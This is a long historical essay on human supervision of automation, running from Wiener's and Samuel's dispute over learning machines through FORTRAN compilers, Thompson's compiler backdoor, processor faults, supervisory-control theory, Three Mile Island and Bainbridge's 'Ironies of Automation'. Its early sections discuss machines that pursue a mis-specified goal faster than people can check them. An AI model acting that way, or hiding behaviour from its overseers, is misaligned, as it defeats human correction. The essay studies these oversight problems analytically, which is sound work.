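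Wiener's example of nuclear war combines both parts. Nobody has enough experience of such a war to train a machine on, so the machine has to be trained on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. Four years later, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that an automaton may give people what they ask for but "won't tell you what to ask for". He wanted systems that showed the consequences of pressing the button in many different circumstances, and when not to press it.

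Wiener went further and claimed that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. That seems too strong, since cascade loops and the building in Simon's example both work because their time scales differ. The danger depends on how much harm the fast layer can do before the slow one checks on it. If a steam valve opens too far for ten seconds, the outer loop can correct the temperature afterwards, but nobody can recall a missile after launch. In his most careful sentence on the subject, Wiener did specify action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene. On that reading, his argument does not apply to most fast machines, and it allows for an automatic cut-out that is as fast as the machine it guards.

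Wiener accepted that people move up to higher levels of control. He expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain beat the machine, "though this level may shift upwards and upwards". He also thought each higher level of policy requires studying a longer past. For instance, one game can be enough to judge a tactic, but judging a strategy takes many. People who move up may therefore need more time to notice a mistake, while the machines below them get faster.

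Wiener rejected premise 3, that the new machines are one more layer like the old ones. He wrote that earlier machines involved only power, while the new ones involved some degree of thinking and communication, so old assumptions about control no longer applied. But Watt's governor already did a little measuring and correcting, so learning is a better way to distinguish the new machines from the old. A governor's maker could at least know the rule it followed, whereas the checkers program's weights came from its games.

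### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of these checkers programs, replied in *Science* in September 1960. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either "the intentions of the human programmer" or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has also specified.

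Some of this criticism is fair. Wiener had compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master, which does suggest that the machine has a will. Newspapers encouraged that reading. A clipping about his warnings in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* is headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

But the bottle factory example does not require the machine to have a will. The only intention involved is the owner's, and the factory carries it out faithfully. Wiener used the stories of genies and magic brooms for the same reason, because the magic in them does exactly what people say. On this point, Samuel's description of a machine is compatible with Wiener's fear and nearly restates it.

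Samuel concedes even more with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. A factory told to maximise output may well derive the aim of buying more glass, which nobody gave it. The owner supplied that aim only in the sense that it follows from what he put in. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) similarly described a computer's conclusions as "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". Theorems are also logical consequences of axioms, yet mathematicians have taken centuries to find some of them. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but a supervisor needs to know what that behaviour will be early enough to change it.

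Samuel's view therefore supports premise 3, since a machine that only passes on human intentions is in that respect like a governor. It also keeps the responsibility with people, which seems right to me. It gives much less support to premise 2, that people stayed in control, or to the conclusion that they need only supervise the top. Both depend on whether anyone can see a mistake and correct it. Samuel set malfunctions aside as infrequent, although much of the boiler guidance is about planning for them.

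A better defense of Samuel is that his checkers program could only move pieces on a board, however surprising its play became. If people restrict what a machine can do, they may not need to predict which of its permitted actions it will take. This addresses much of Wiener's worry about machines with few and harmless outputs, but not about one that runs a factory or launches missiles.

Samuel returned to the dispute two decades later, in comments on an essay that Wiener had written in 1952. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called the essay level-headed but wrote that Wiener had gone on to develop an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel argued that these fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified" and that the computer had contributed a great deal to human progress.

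By 1981 that was a fair description of what computers had done. How much it counts against Wiener depends on what people had used them for. An earlier draft by Samuel noted that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to belong to people. But the published comments also say that people had mainly used them to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was "still not fully realized". Most of those computers, then, were not learning machines that acted on the world faster than anyone could check them, so their good record did little to test his warning.

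## How programmers stopped reading machine code, 1952 to the present

While Wiener and Samuel argued about machines that learn, programmers were already handing part of their own job to a program. In the early 1950s they wrote nearly everything in machine language, the numbers a processor executes, or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. A compiler lets them write a formula and translates it for them. In FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957 for its 704 computer, a programmer could write

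`C = A + B`

and get three instructions like these:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `CLA A` | Load the number stored at A into the accumulator, where the 704 did its arithmetic |
| `FAD B` | Add the number stored at B |
| `STO C` | Store the result at C |

The compiler also chooses the places in memory that A, B and C stand for. Anyone who knows the 704 can check the translation of a line this short at a glance.

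Longer lines are harder to follow. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, give this one, which finds a root of a quadratic equation:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The compiled program computes `B/2.0` only once, although the expression appears twice, and squares it by multiplying it by itself. If the programmer changes the exponent from 2 to 2.01, the compiled program has to call a slower routine for general powers. The two lines look almost the same, so someone who reads only the FORTRAN could easily miss the difference in speed.

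### Hopper's compiling routine

Grace Hopper, a mathematician who worked on the UNIVAC computer at Remington Rand, thought of compiling as adding a layer. *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) describes how the computer first takes over the mathematician's arithmetic, which turns the mathematician into a programmer. Writing and checking programs eventually becomes dull, and vice-presidents start to notice the cost. Hopper proposed a "third level of operation", at which the computer would put the program together. The programmer could then go back to being a mathematician and wouldn't need to know the machine's instruction code.

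Her example was the formula $y = e^{-x^2}\sin cx$:

1. The mathematician breaks the formula into small operations, such as squaring $x$ or taking a sine.
2. For each operation, the mathematician looks up a code name in a catalogue and lists the quantities that go in and come out.
3. The compiling routine finds the matching subroutine, a ready-made piece of program, in a library.
4. It copies the subroutine into the new program, corrects the memory addresses and adds instructions to pass the numbers along.
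5. It records where it put each subroutine.

In this scheme, the mathematician mainly had to trust the library of subroutines. Experienced programmers had written these and tested them on the computer, so the mathematician could ignore the lower layer. Hopper advised beginners not to tamper with the subroutines.

Hopper admitted that the standard format wasted some time on unnecessary transfers of data. For heavily used programs, she suggested removing these transfers from the compiled version before running it again, so someone would presumably have to read that version. She was already planning a fourth level, a routine that would take a formula and work out the formulas for its derivatives, and she expected more levels above that.

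The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* dates her A-0 compiler to 1952 and calls it the first. According to MacTutor, A-0 kept its routines on magnetic tape and fetched them by number. Knuth and Trabb Pardo's *The Early Development of Programming Languages* lists several attempts at higher-level languages from 1945 onwards, so whether A-0 was first depends on what counts as a compiler.

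### Objections about speed and control

John Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager at IBM in late 1953, largely to save money. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), Backus recalls that programmers usually cost a computer centre at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore make up three-quarters of the cost of running a computer.

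Programmers doubted, with good reason, that an automatic system could produce programs that ran as fast as their own. Existing systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. On older machines, arithmetic with decimal fractions was so slow that it hid other inefficiencies, but the 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, so those inefficiencies would be obvious. Backus's group feared that users would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

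For that reason, the group considered the language easy and the compiler hard. The 704 had only three index registers, which programs used for stepping through lists of data. An early section of the compiler wrote instructions as if the number of registers were unlimited. A later section simulated the program to estimate how often each part would run, and another used those estimates to fit the instructions to the three real registers. For more than two years, the group kept telling customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months. It finished in April 1957.

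The other main objection was about control. Haldar's essay *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* describes programmers who wondered how they could trust what was happening if they hadn't written it "down to the metal". *Session 10* (1960) records one such programmer, Mersel, at a symposium on machine translation. He said that debugging was harder in a compiled language, because with machine language a programmer could at least find out why the program had failed. In his experience, users still had to know the machine to avoid trouble. He also doubted FORTRAN's efficiency. He said some of his better programmers had looked at compiled code and concluded that if it was 90% as good as the average programmer's work, the average programmer deserved to be fired.

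Kelly, another speaker, replied that researchers have to rewrite their programs again and again, and that they can put up with some inefficiency if a compiler lets them try an idea in four days rather than four weeks. Mersel's advice was "to use compilers, but never wait for one".

### What won programmers over

Backus and colleagues described an early FORTRAN job in which a programmer took a one-day course, then wrote 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but he found his mistake by studying them, without examining the machine's memory, and corrected one FORTRAN statement. He thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The FORTRAN team chose this example and warned that such a case seldom gives a good measure of a system. It still answers part of Mersel's objection,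 because the programmer debugged his work without going down to machine language.

The evidence from customers is better. Ryckman reported in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that at General Motors, FORTRAN accounted for 40% of the 704's workload within eight months, and programming and coding effort fell by a factor of five to ten. The total cost, including computer time, fell by a factor of 2.5.

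Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that, with a compiler, a debugged instruction cost on average about a quarter of what it cost in assembly language. He added that compiled and hand-written programs for the same job were about equally long, which suggests that the compiler wasn't lowering this figure by padding its output with useless instructions. By then FORTRAN was producing more than half the instructions for 66 IBM 704s at some sixty sites. Haldar's essay extends this to all code on IBM computers, which goes well beyond what Backus reported.

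Backus and Heising (1964) wrote in *FORTRAN* that a compiled program usually compared well in speed with a hand-written one, as long as the user wrote loops with the `DO` statement and avoided wasteful steps. So users still had to know a little about the layer below to get good results. Skilled programmers could still sometimes write faster code than a compiler, but there were few of them and their time was expensive. Programmers adopted FORTRAN mainly because it was fast enough and saved so much labour.

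### Why trust in compilers was reasonable

Programmers kept reading machine code after the compiler arrived. Ryckman remembered that it was "great sport" to scan the compiled program and "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". The FORTRAN team read it too. Backus said in *Transcript of Presentation* that the compiler sometimes changed a program so radically that they suspected an error, and realised it was correct only after studying the result carefully. A `DO` statement might produce no instructions in one place and many in another, scattered throughout the program.

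Like the checkers program that worried Wiener, the FORTRAN compiler surprised the people who wrote it. But specialists on the team could explain the surprises afterwards. Nelson or Ziller could figure out how the indexing worked, and Sheridan could explain what had happened to an expression. They also had time to do so, because a compiler finishes before the program it produces starts to run. A programmer can test a compiled program for a month before relying on it, whereas nobody can pause a steam engine after the governor responds and before the valve moves.

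FORTRAN also had a written definition. Its manual of October 1956 set out the form and meaning of 32 kinds of statement in only 51 pages. When a result was wrong, a user could look up what the statement was supposed to do and could check whether the mistake was their own or the compiler's. The manual defined the language in ordinary English and left many gaps, but using it was much better than inferring the rules from the output.

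Repeatable output also helped people find faults. John Van Gardner, an IBM field engineer, had customers whose compiled programs sometimes failed for no apparent reason. When they compiled the same source again, the new program worked. In Van Gardner, in *Fortran And The Genesis Of Project Intercept*, he describes how he found the cause:

1. He compared the two decks of punched cards and found that they differed, although the same source should always give the same deck.
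2. The compiler ran in sections, so he added instructions that summed everything in memory after each section and saved the totals from a good run.
3. On the next bad run, the machine stopped at the first section whose total didn't match.
4. Comparing the memory contents from a good and a bad run, he found four words that were all zeros in the bad one.
5. The compiler had read those words from a magnetic drum, probably at the wrong address. Its own check compared a stored total with the sum of the data, but an empty part of the drum has a stored total of zero and data that sum to zero, so the check passed.

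Replacing some vacuum tubes in the drum's counter circuits solved the problem. The fault was in the hardware, though the customers had blamed their programs or the compiler. Because the compiler's output was repeatable, Van Gardner could locate the fault without fully understanding the compiler. IBM later began running FORTRAN on new machines at the factory before shipping them.

A compiler bug that gives the same wrong output every time will pass this kind of comparison. IBM depended on its many users to find such bugs. Until late summer 1957, telegrams, letters and phone calls about errors came in from all over the country. Hal Stern passed each problem to the person responsible for that section of the compiler, then sent correction cards to every site. When one customer found a bug, the others soon got the fix, even if they had never run into it.

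Accounts differ on how much of the compiler itself customers could see. Backus recalled that IBM sent every site a complete listing four or five inches thick, known as the "Tome". Van Gardner remembered that there were no listings in the field, because IBM feared competitors would copy them. He recalled that his branch manager finally obtained one on microfilm, which had to stay under IBM's control. Both were writing years later. Either way, someone at IBM could still read and repair the compiler.

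es617 named the specification and repeatable output as reasons for trust. This history adds two more: many users ran into the same faults, and specialists could fix them.

### Tampering and compiler bugs

These four reasons apply best to honest mistakes. Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, discussed deliberate tampering in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He argued that reading a program's source code cannot by itself establish that the program is safe to trust. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," he said. The computer runs the compiler's output, and the compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler produced. If someone has tampered with a compiler, it can add hidden behaviour to the programs it translates without any sign of this in their source code or the compiler's own.

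Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all computing, since hardly anyone builds their own compiler and processor. David A. Wheeler proposed a practical check in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its output is repeatable, the final version should match it bit for bit. The check fails only if both compilers contain the same tampering, which is much harder to arrange. This is a more elaborate version of what Van Gardner did with his two decks of cards.

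Ordinary bugs are common even in heavily used compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they could find bugs without knowing the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong instructions for others.

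This shows that having many users isn't enough to find all the bugs. But few people would write programs as strange as Csmith's, so many of these bugs had probably done little harm. Users find the faults they commonly run into, which is most of what an ordinary programmer needs, but someone writing software for a reactor needs more.

For CompCert, a C compiler, Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France wrote exact definitions of what C programs and machine instructions do. They then proved, with software checking every step, that the compiler's translation preserves the program's meaning. Csmith found errors in early versions of CompCert, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. In the proved middle part, where other compilers had many bugs, Yang and colleagues found none in about six years of processor time. The proof holds only if the definitions are right and the processor does what its manual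 describes, and it doesn't show that the programmer wrote the right program.

### Faults below the compiler

Processors don't always do that. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers when he noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor gave wrong answers. The processor looked up values in a table as it divided, and five of the entries were wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

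Intel estimated that a typical user would meet a Pentium division error once in 27,000 years, while IBM's estimate for a heavy spreadsheet user was once in 24 days. Intel eventually offered free replacements and took a charge of $475 million. Running the same division twice on a Pentium would not have revealed the fault, because every affected chip made the same mistake each time, but running it on an older processor gave the right answer.

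Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that researchers published in January 2018, could expose passwords and other secret data even though the processors' answers were correct. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can work out the secret data by timing later memory accesses. The manuals defined what each instruction should compute, but nobody had specified what its timing must not reveal. Processors had been guessing ahead since the 1990s, so many specialists had worked with this layer for two decades without noticing the danger.

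Since 2021, operators of large data centres have also reported individual processors that give wrong results without signalling an error. Hochschild and colleagues at Google, in *Cores that don't count* (2021), found a few faulty cores (a processor's separate computing units) per several thousand machines. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a faulty core that computed the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0 instead of 156, although it got $1.1^{52}$ right. A program that used this calculation to find file sizes treated some files as empty, and their data went missing.

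In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang and colleagues studied more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that about 3.6 in every 10,000 were faulty. The company caught most of these in tests before using them for real work. The risk is small for the owner of one computer, but without any screening, a job that runs on 10,000 such processors would have a 97% chance of using at least one faulty processor, since $1 - (1 - 0.00036)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.97$.

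Large AI training runs use that many chips. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 graphics processors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of that training and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. Those six can only include corruption that somebody detected.

These faults weaken two of the reasons for trusting compilers. The output may no longer be repeatable, and other users can't report a fault that exists in only one core of one machine. The remedy is again to do the same work on different hardware and compare the results, but doing this for everything takes at least twice as much computing. Data-centre operators mostly rely on regular processor tests instead, and accept that some errors will get through.

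### Who still reads machine code

Most programmers stopped writing machine instructions and no longer read them routinely. They still tested what their programs did, and they could usually fix a wrong result in the source code, as the programmer with 47 FORTRAN statements did. So the operator claim, that the person at the top needs to watch only that layer, is true of them most of the time.

Some people still check the lower layers, as they did with the boiler. Compiler developers read machine instructions when someone reports a bug, and so do programmers who need as much speed as possible. Security researchers look for behaviour that the manuals leave out. After the Pentium fault, Intel made much more use of mathematical proof to check its arithmetic circuits, and data-centre operators search for faulty processor cores. These specialists are a small minority, but one correction to a compiler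 can reach millions of programmers who will never know it was needed.

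## Control rooms and the supervisor's job, 1958 to 1984

People can test a compiled program before relying on it, but the processes in a chemical plant continue while staff decide whether to trust its computer. Engineers who put computers into plants therefore had to plan for a computer failing in the middle of a shift.

In 1958 a power station in Louisiana installed a computer to monitor its equipment. The next year Texaco used a computer to help control a unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. It read 72 temperatures and 26 flows, worked out how to share the feed among five reactors, and changed the setpoints of the ordinary controllers, acting as the outer loop of a cascade. Process computers of the time typically ran for only 50 to 100 hours between failures, but when this one stopped, the controllers could keep holding their last setpoints and the operators could change those by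 hand.

In 1962 the British company ICI replaced the pneumatic controllers at its soda works in Fleetwood with one computer, which took 224 measurements and moved 129 valves directly. The plant needed far fewer instruments, but a computer fault could affect all 129 valves, where a fault in a pneumatic controller had affected only one. Plants that copied the idea often bought a standby computer or kept hand controls for the most important valves.

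### Working a remote arm through a delay

Engineers developed the theory of supervisory control for a different job, moving mechanical arms in places where it was too dangerous or expensive to send people. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth sees the result of each movement at least that long after commanding it.

If the operator corrects continuously, the delay causes hunting. Suppose they move the arm at a speed $k$ times the error $e$ on the screen, and what they see is $\tau$ seconds out of date:

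$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t-\tau)$$

The error dies away only if $k\tau < \pi/2$. With a delay of 2.6 seconds, $k$ must stay below about 0.6 per second, and any stronger correction makes the swings grow.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much a delay slows down a simple task. Two years later, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators had spontaneously hit on a way to stay stable. They made a move, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next one. If a task needs $N$ waits, it takes roughly

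$$T = T_0 + N\tau$$

where $T_0$ is the time without delay. Moving and waiting works, but it is slow. Sheridan's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, had three people, himself included, pick up a simulated block with two fingers and put it in a hole. Their average times were 72 to 91 seconds without delay and 230 to 287 seconds with a delay of 12.8 seconds. Each extra second of delay therefore cost them 11 to 17 seconds.

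McCandlish then let two subjects hand parts of the job to three short routines at the remote end. One gripped and lifted the block, using touch sensors in the fingers. Another lowered the block and searched for the hole, and a third set the block down and let go. The operator decided when to start each routine and could switch it off.

| Subject and delay | Commands by hand | Commands with routines | Seconds by hand | Seconds with routines |
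|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no delay | 20.0 | 18.7 | 90 | 140 |
| B, no delay | 22.0 | 17.1 | 91 | 129 |
| A, 12.8 s | 30.3 | 20.5 | 210 | 207 |
| B, 12.8 s | 24.2 | 16.4 | 230 | 286 |

With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both subjects, but they didn't reliably save time. Without a delay, they made the job slower, which irritated both men. McCandlish used the number of commands as a measure of attention, so the routines mainly saved attention. Subject A objected when he had to return to working by hand with the long delay. McCandlish also saw some signs that the subjects were more careless with the routines, but the difference in errors wasn't statistically significant, and two subjects are far too few to settle the question.

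Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, set out the general idea for manipulators that would take commands from Earth and do complicated work on the Moon and beyond. Sheridan writes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the arrangement has advantages even without a delay, because a remote machine sometimes has to react faster than a distant person can, for example to avoid dropping something. He describes a supervisor who sends down goals, constraints and plans, gets back reports of progress and difficulties, and can also ask for the raw sensor data.

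### Six functions and ten levels

Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. An undersea arm built at MIT in the late 1970s makes a good example. Suppose the operator wants to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box:

1. In planning, the operator splits the job into removing the nut and putting it away.
2. In programming, they move the arm to the nut, record the position, and enter steps such as turning the hand and pulling. If the pull meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the bolt and the arm turns it again.
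3. In monitoring, they watch the arm run the program.
4. In diagnosing, they work out why, say, the arm keeps turning a nut that never comes free.
5. In intervening, they press a stop button or pull on the control handle.
6. In learning, they improve the program and save it for the next nut.

Even on this small machine, the operator could not take control immediately. By the time the operator grabbed the handle, the arm had usually moved away from the position the handle represented, so the computer first had to remove the mismatch.

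Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, considered monitoring and detecting failures perhaps the supervisor's central task, since the machine does the controlling as long as conditions are normal. When they aren't, the supervisor must become an active controller again. Moray also noted that there was very little direct research on supervisory control, and much of his advice came from laboratory tasks quite unlike a control room.

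How much the computer should do alone is a separate choice. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale for it. The table applies the scale to an overheating pump, following a later wording reproduced in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019).

| Level | What happens when the pump overheats |
|---|---|
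| 1 | The operator notices, decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer lists every option, such as slowing the pump or starting the spare |
| 3 | It narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | It suggests one, such as switching to the spare |
| 5 | It switches if the operator approves |
| 6 | It switches after 30 seconds unless the operator forbids it |
| 7 | It switches, then always informs the operator |
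| 8 | It switches and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | It switches and informs the operator only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | It decides and acts without regard to the operator |

The best level depends a lot on how much time there is. If the pump will seize within ten seconds, waiting for approval at level 5 is useless. At level 6, the right to forbid the switch helps only if 30 seconds is long enough to understand the problem. The same scale can describe quite different jobs. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, puts the decision aids then reaching air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5.

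*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises the scale for having only one dimension, so that more automation has to mean less human control, when a designer can aim for plenty of both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already refined the scale in 2000 by separating four stages: collecting information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system could then be highly automated at one stage and manual at another. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* defends the original scale, explaining that it was meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and that Sheridan and Verplank never intended it as design guidance.

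That is a fair defence, but another gap matters more here. The scale covers whether the computer informs the operator, but not whether the information is true. A year after Sheridan and Verplank's report, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania had a relief valve that worked at roughly level 7. It opened and closed automatically, and a lamp in the control room indicated what it had done.

### Three Mile Island

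The second reactor at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor. Water under high pressure carried heat from the core to two steam generators, which boiled separate water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, normally part water and part steam, kept the pressure steady. The relief valve sat on top of the tank, with a block valve that operators could close if the relief valve leaked.

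The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979.

| Time from start | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pumps that feed the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down | Alarms begin |
| 3 s | Pressure rises and the relief valve opens | Its lamp comes on |
| 8 s | Control rods drop and end the chain reaction | Operators see the shutdown |
| 13 s | Pressure has fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it sticks open | The lamp goes out |
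| 2 min | Emergency pumps start, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute | The pressuriser's water level is rising |
| 4½ min | Water keeps escaping through the valve | Operators stop one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 8 min | No backup feedwater has reached the steam generators | An operator finds two closed valves and opens them |
| 73 to 100 min | The main coolant pumps shake because steam has mixed with the water | Operators switch off all four pumps |
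| 2 h 22 min | The leak stops | A newly arrived shift supervisor has the block valve closed |
| About 16 h | Forced cooling resumes | Operators restart a coolant pump |

The lamp was lit while current flowed to the solenoid, the electromagnet that opened the relief valve. When the current stopped, the lamp went out whether or not the valve had closed. The lamp showed the command sent to the valve, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. The reactor originally had no lamp for this valve. The owners added it after an incident a year earlier, when the valve opened and nothing on the panel alerted the operators.

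Because the lamp was out, the operators believed the valve was closed. They judged the amount of water in the whole system by the level in the pressuriser, which is reasonable as long as there is no steam anywhere else. But as pressure fell, water boiled elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system was losing water. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel.

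Their training reinforced the mistake. Instructors had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure can jump dangerously. Cutting back the emergency pumps would have been the right response if the system had been overfull and the valve closed.

Other readings contradicted this picture. Water at 580°F (304°C) boils once the pressure falls below about 1,330 pounds per square inch, so anyone who compared the temperature and pressure with a steam table could have seen that the coolant was boiling. Nothing on the panel combined the two numbers. The pipe beyond the relief valve reached 285°F, and the emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But some valve there had been leaking for a while, and the crew were used to readings near 200°F. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of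 the panel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one of the operators later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

About half of the core melted, although nobody knew this for certain until engineers got inside the reactor years later. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and people nearby received a smaller dose, on average, than they would from a chest X-ray.

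The operators could have closed the block valve with a switch, but they misunderstood the state of the plant and so lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. A supervisor who can intervene but misunderstands the situation can therefore do worse than one who does nothing.

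But this isn't a good reason to remove the operators. They stopped the leak by closing the block valve, and the automatic system could not detect that another valve was stuck.

### What changed in the control room

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, required plants to indicate the positions of relief and safety valves directly. The signal had to come from a reliable position detector on the valve or a reliable indication of flow in the pipe downstream. Either would have shown the leak at Three Mile Island within seconds.

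Regulators also required an instrument that shows how close the coolant is to boiling, given its temperature and pressure, and a single display of the most important safety readings. New emergency procedures started from symptoms, such as insufficient cooling, so that operators could respond before diagnosing the cause. Each shift got a technical adviser trained in engineering. Operators began to practise on simulators that reproduced their own control rooms. Before the accident, the training simulator could not reproduce this combination of a leak and a rising level.

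Operators had never been responsible for the first few seconds of an emergency, and none of this changed that. A reactor's protection system typically measures quantities such as pressure with four independent channels and shuts the reactor down when any two of them exceed a limit, so one broken channel can't prevent a shutdown or cause one. Electromagnets hold the control rods up, so a power cut drops them into the core. The rods therefore fail safely, but the relief valve's lamp did not. Operators read a dark lamp as safe, even though it could also be dark because its bulb had burnt out or when the valve had stuck open.

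A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. An hour later, a reactor of that size still generates roughly 30 megawatts. Under safety rules in several countries, including Britain and Germany, designers are therefore expected to show that a plant can handle an accident for about the first 30 minutes without operator action. The automatic system gives operators time to work out what has happened, but they still need suitable instruments to do so.

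### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) brought together the problems of this job in five pages. Bainbridge first argued that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but designers also make mistakes, and they leave operators whatever tasks they couldn't think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, with little support for the operator.

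She bases her argument about skill on how people control a process by hand. An experienced operator moves it to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. Skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act, so an expert who has watched a screen for years may have become a beginner again. If he takes over and the process starts to oscillate, he can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own control. He also needs more skill than an ordinary shift requires, because he will usually take over when something unusual is wrong.

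Knowledge also fades when people don't use it, and operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge was concerned that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's present state, and this knowledge quickly goes out of date. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time.

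She thought monitoring was no easier. According to experiments from the 1940s, people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control also hides faults by compensating for them, as with the scaled heating coil, until it can't compensate any further.

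Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is deciding correctly. The operator can't follow its calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the monitor has "an impossible task" if the computer is being used because human judgement isn't good enough.

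This argument is convincing when the operator has only their own judgement to compare with the computer's, but it is too strong as a general rule because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. A building manager who can't recalculate a valve position can still check the room temperature with a thermometer. Anyone could have exposed the Pentium's wrong answer with one multiplication. Checking the computer is impossible only where nobody has an independent measure of success, or where that measure arrives after the damage.

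Bainbridge also described a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She was sympathetic to the operators, explaining that monitoring is boring but carries great responsibility, and gives people no chance to keep up the skills they need to meet it.

Her remedies depend on the process:

- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically.
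- Where a failure develops within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable. If nobody can achieve that and the cost of failure is unacceptable, people shouldn't build the plant.
- Where there is a little more time, operators can use responses they have practised until they are automatic, to hold the plant steady while they think.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor unusual movements of their own variables, so that compensation doesn't hide a growing fault.
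- Instruments wired directly to the plant should show the most important readings, with computer displays for the detail.
- Operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that suggestion is laughable, practise on a simulator.

She recommended teaching general strategies for rare faults, since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

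Some of these remedies are hard to combine. If operators must be able to trace a computer's decisions, it has to use methods and a pace they can follow, which may defeat the purpose of installing it. Operators may also learn less about the plant from a very clear display because they don't have to think about what it means. Bainbridge admitted that the answers would differ from plant to plant. She accepted that computers could help, and cited a simulator study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit.

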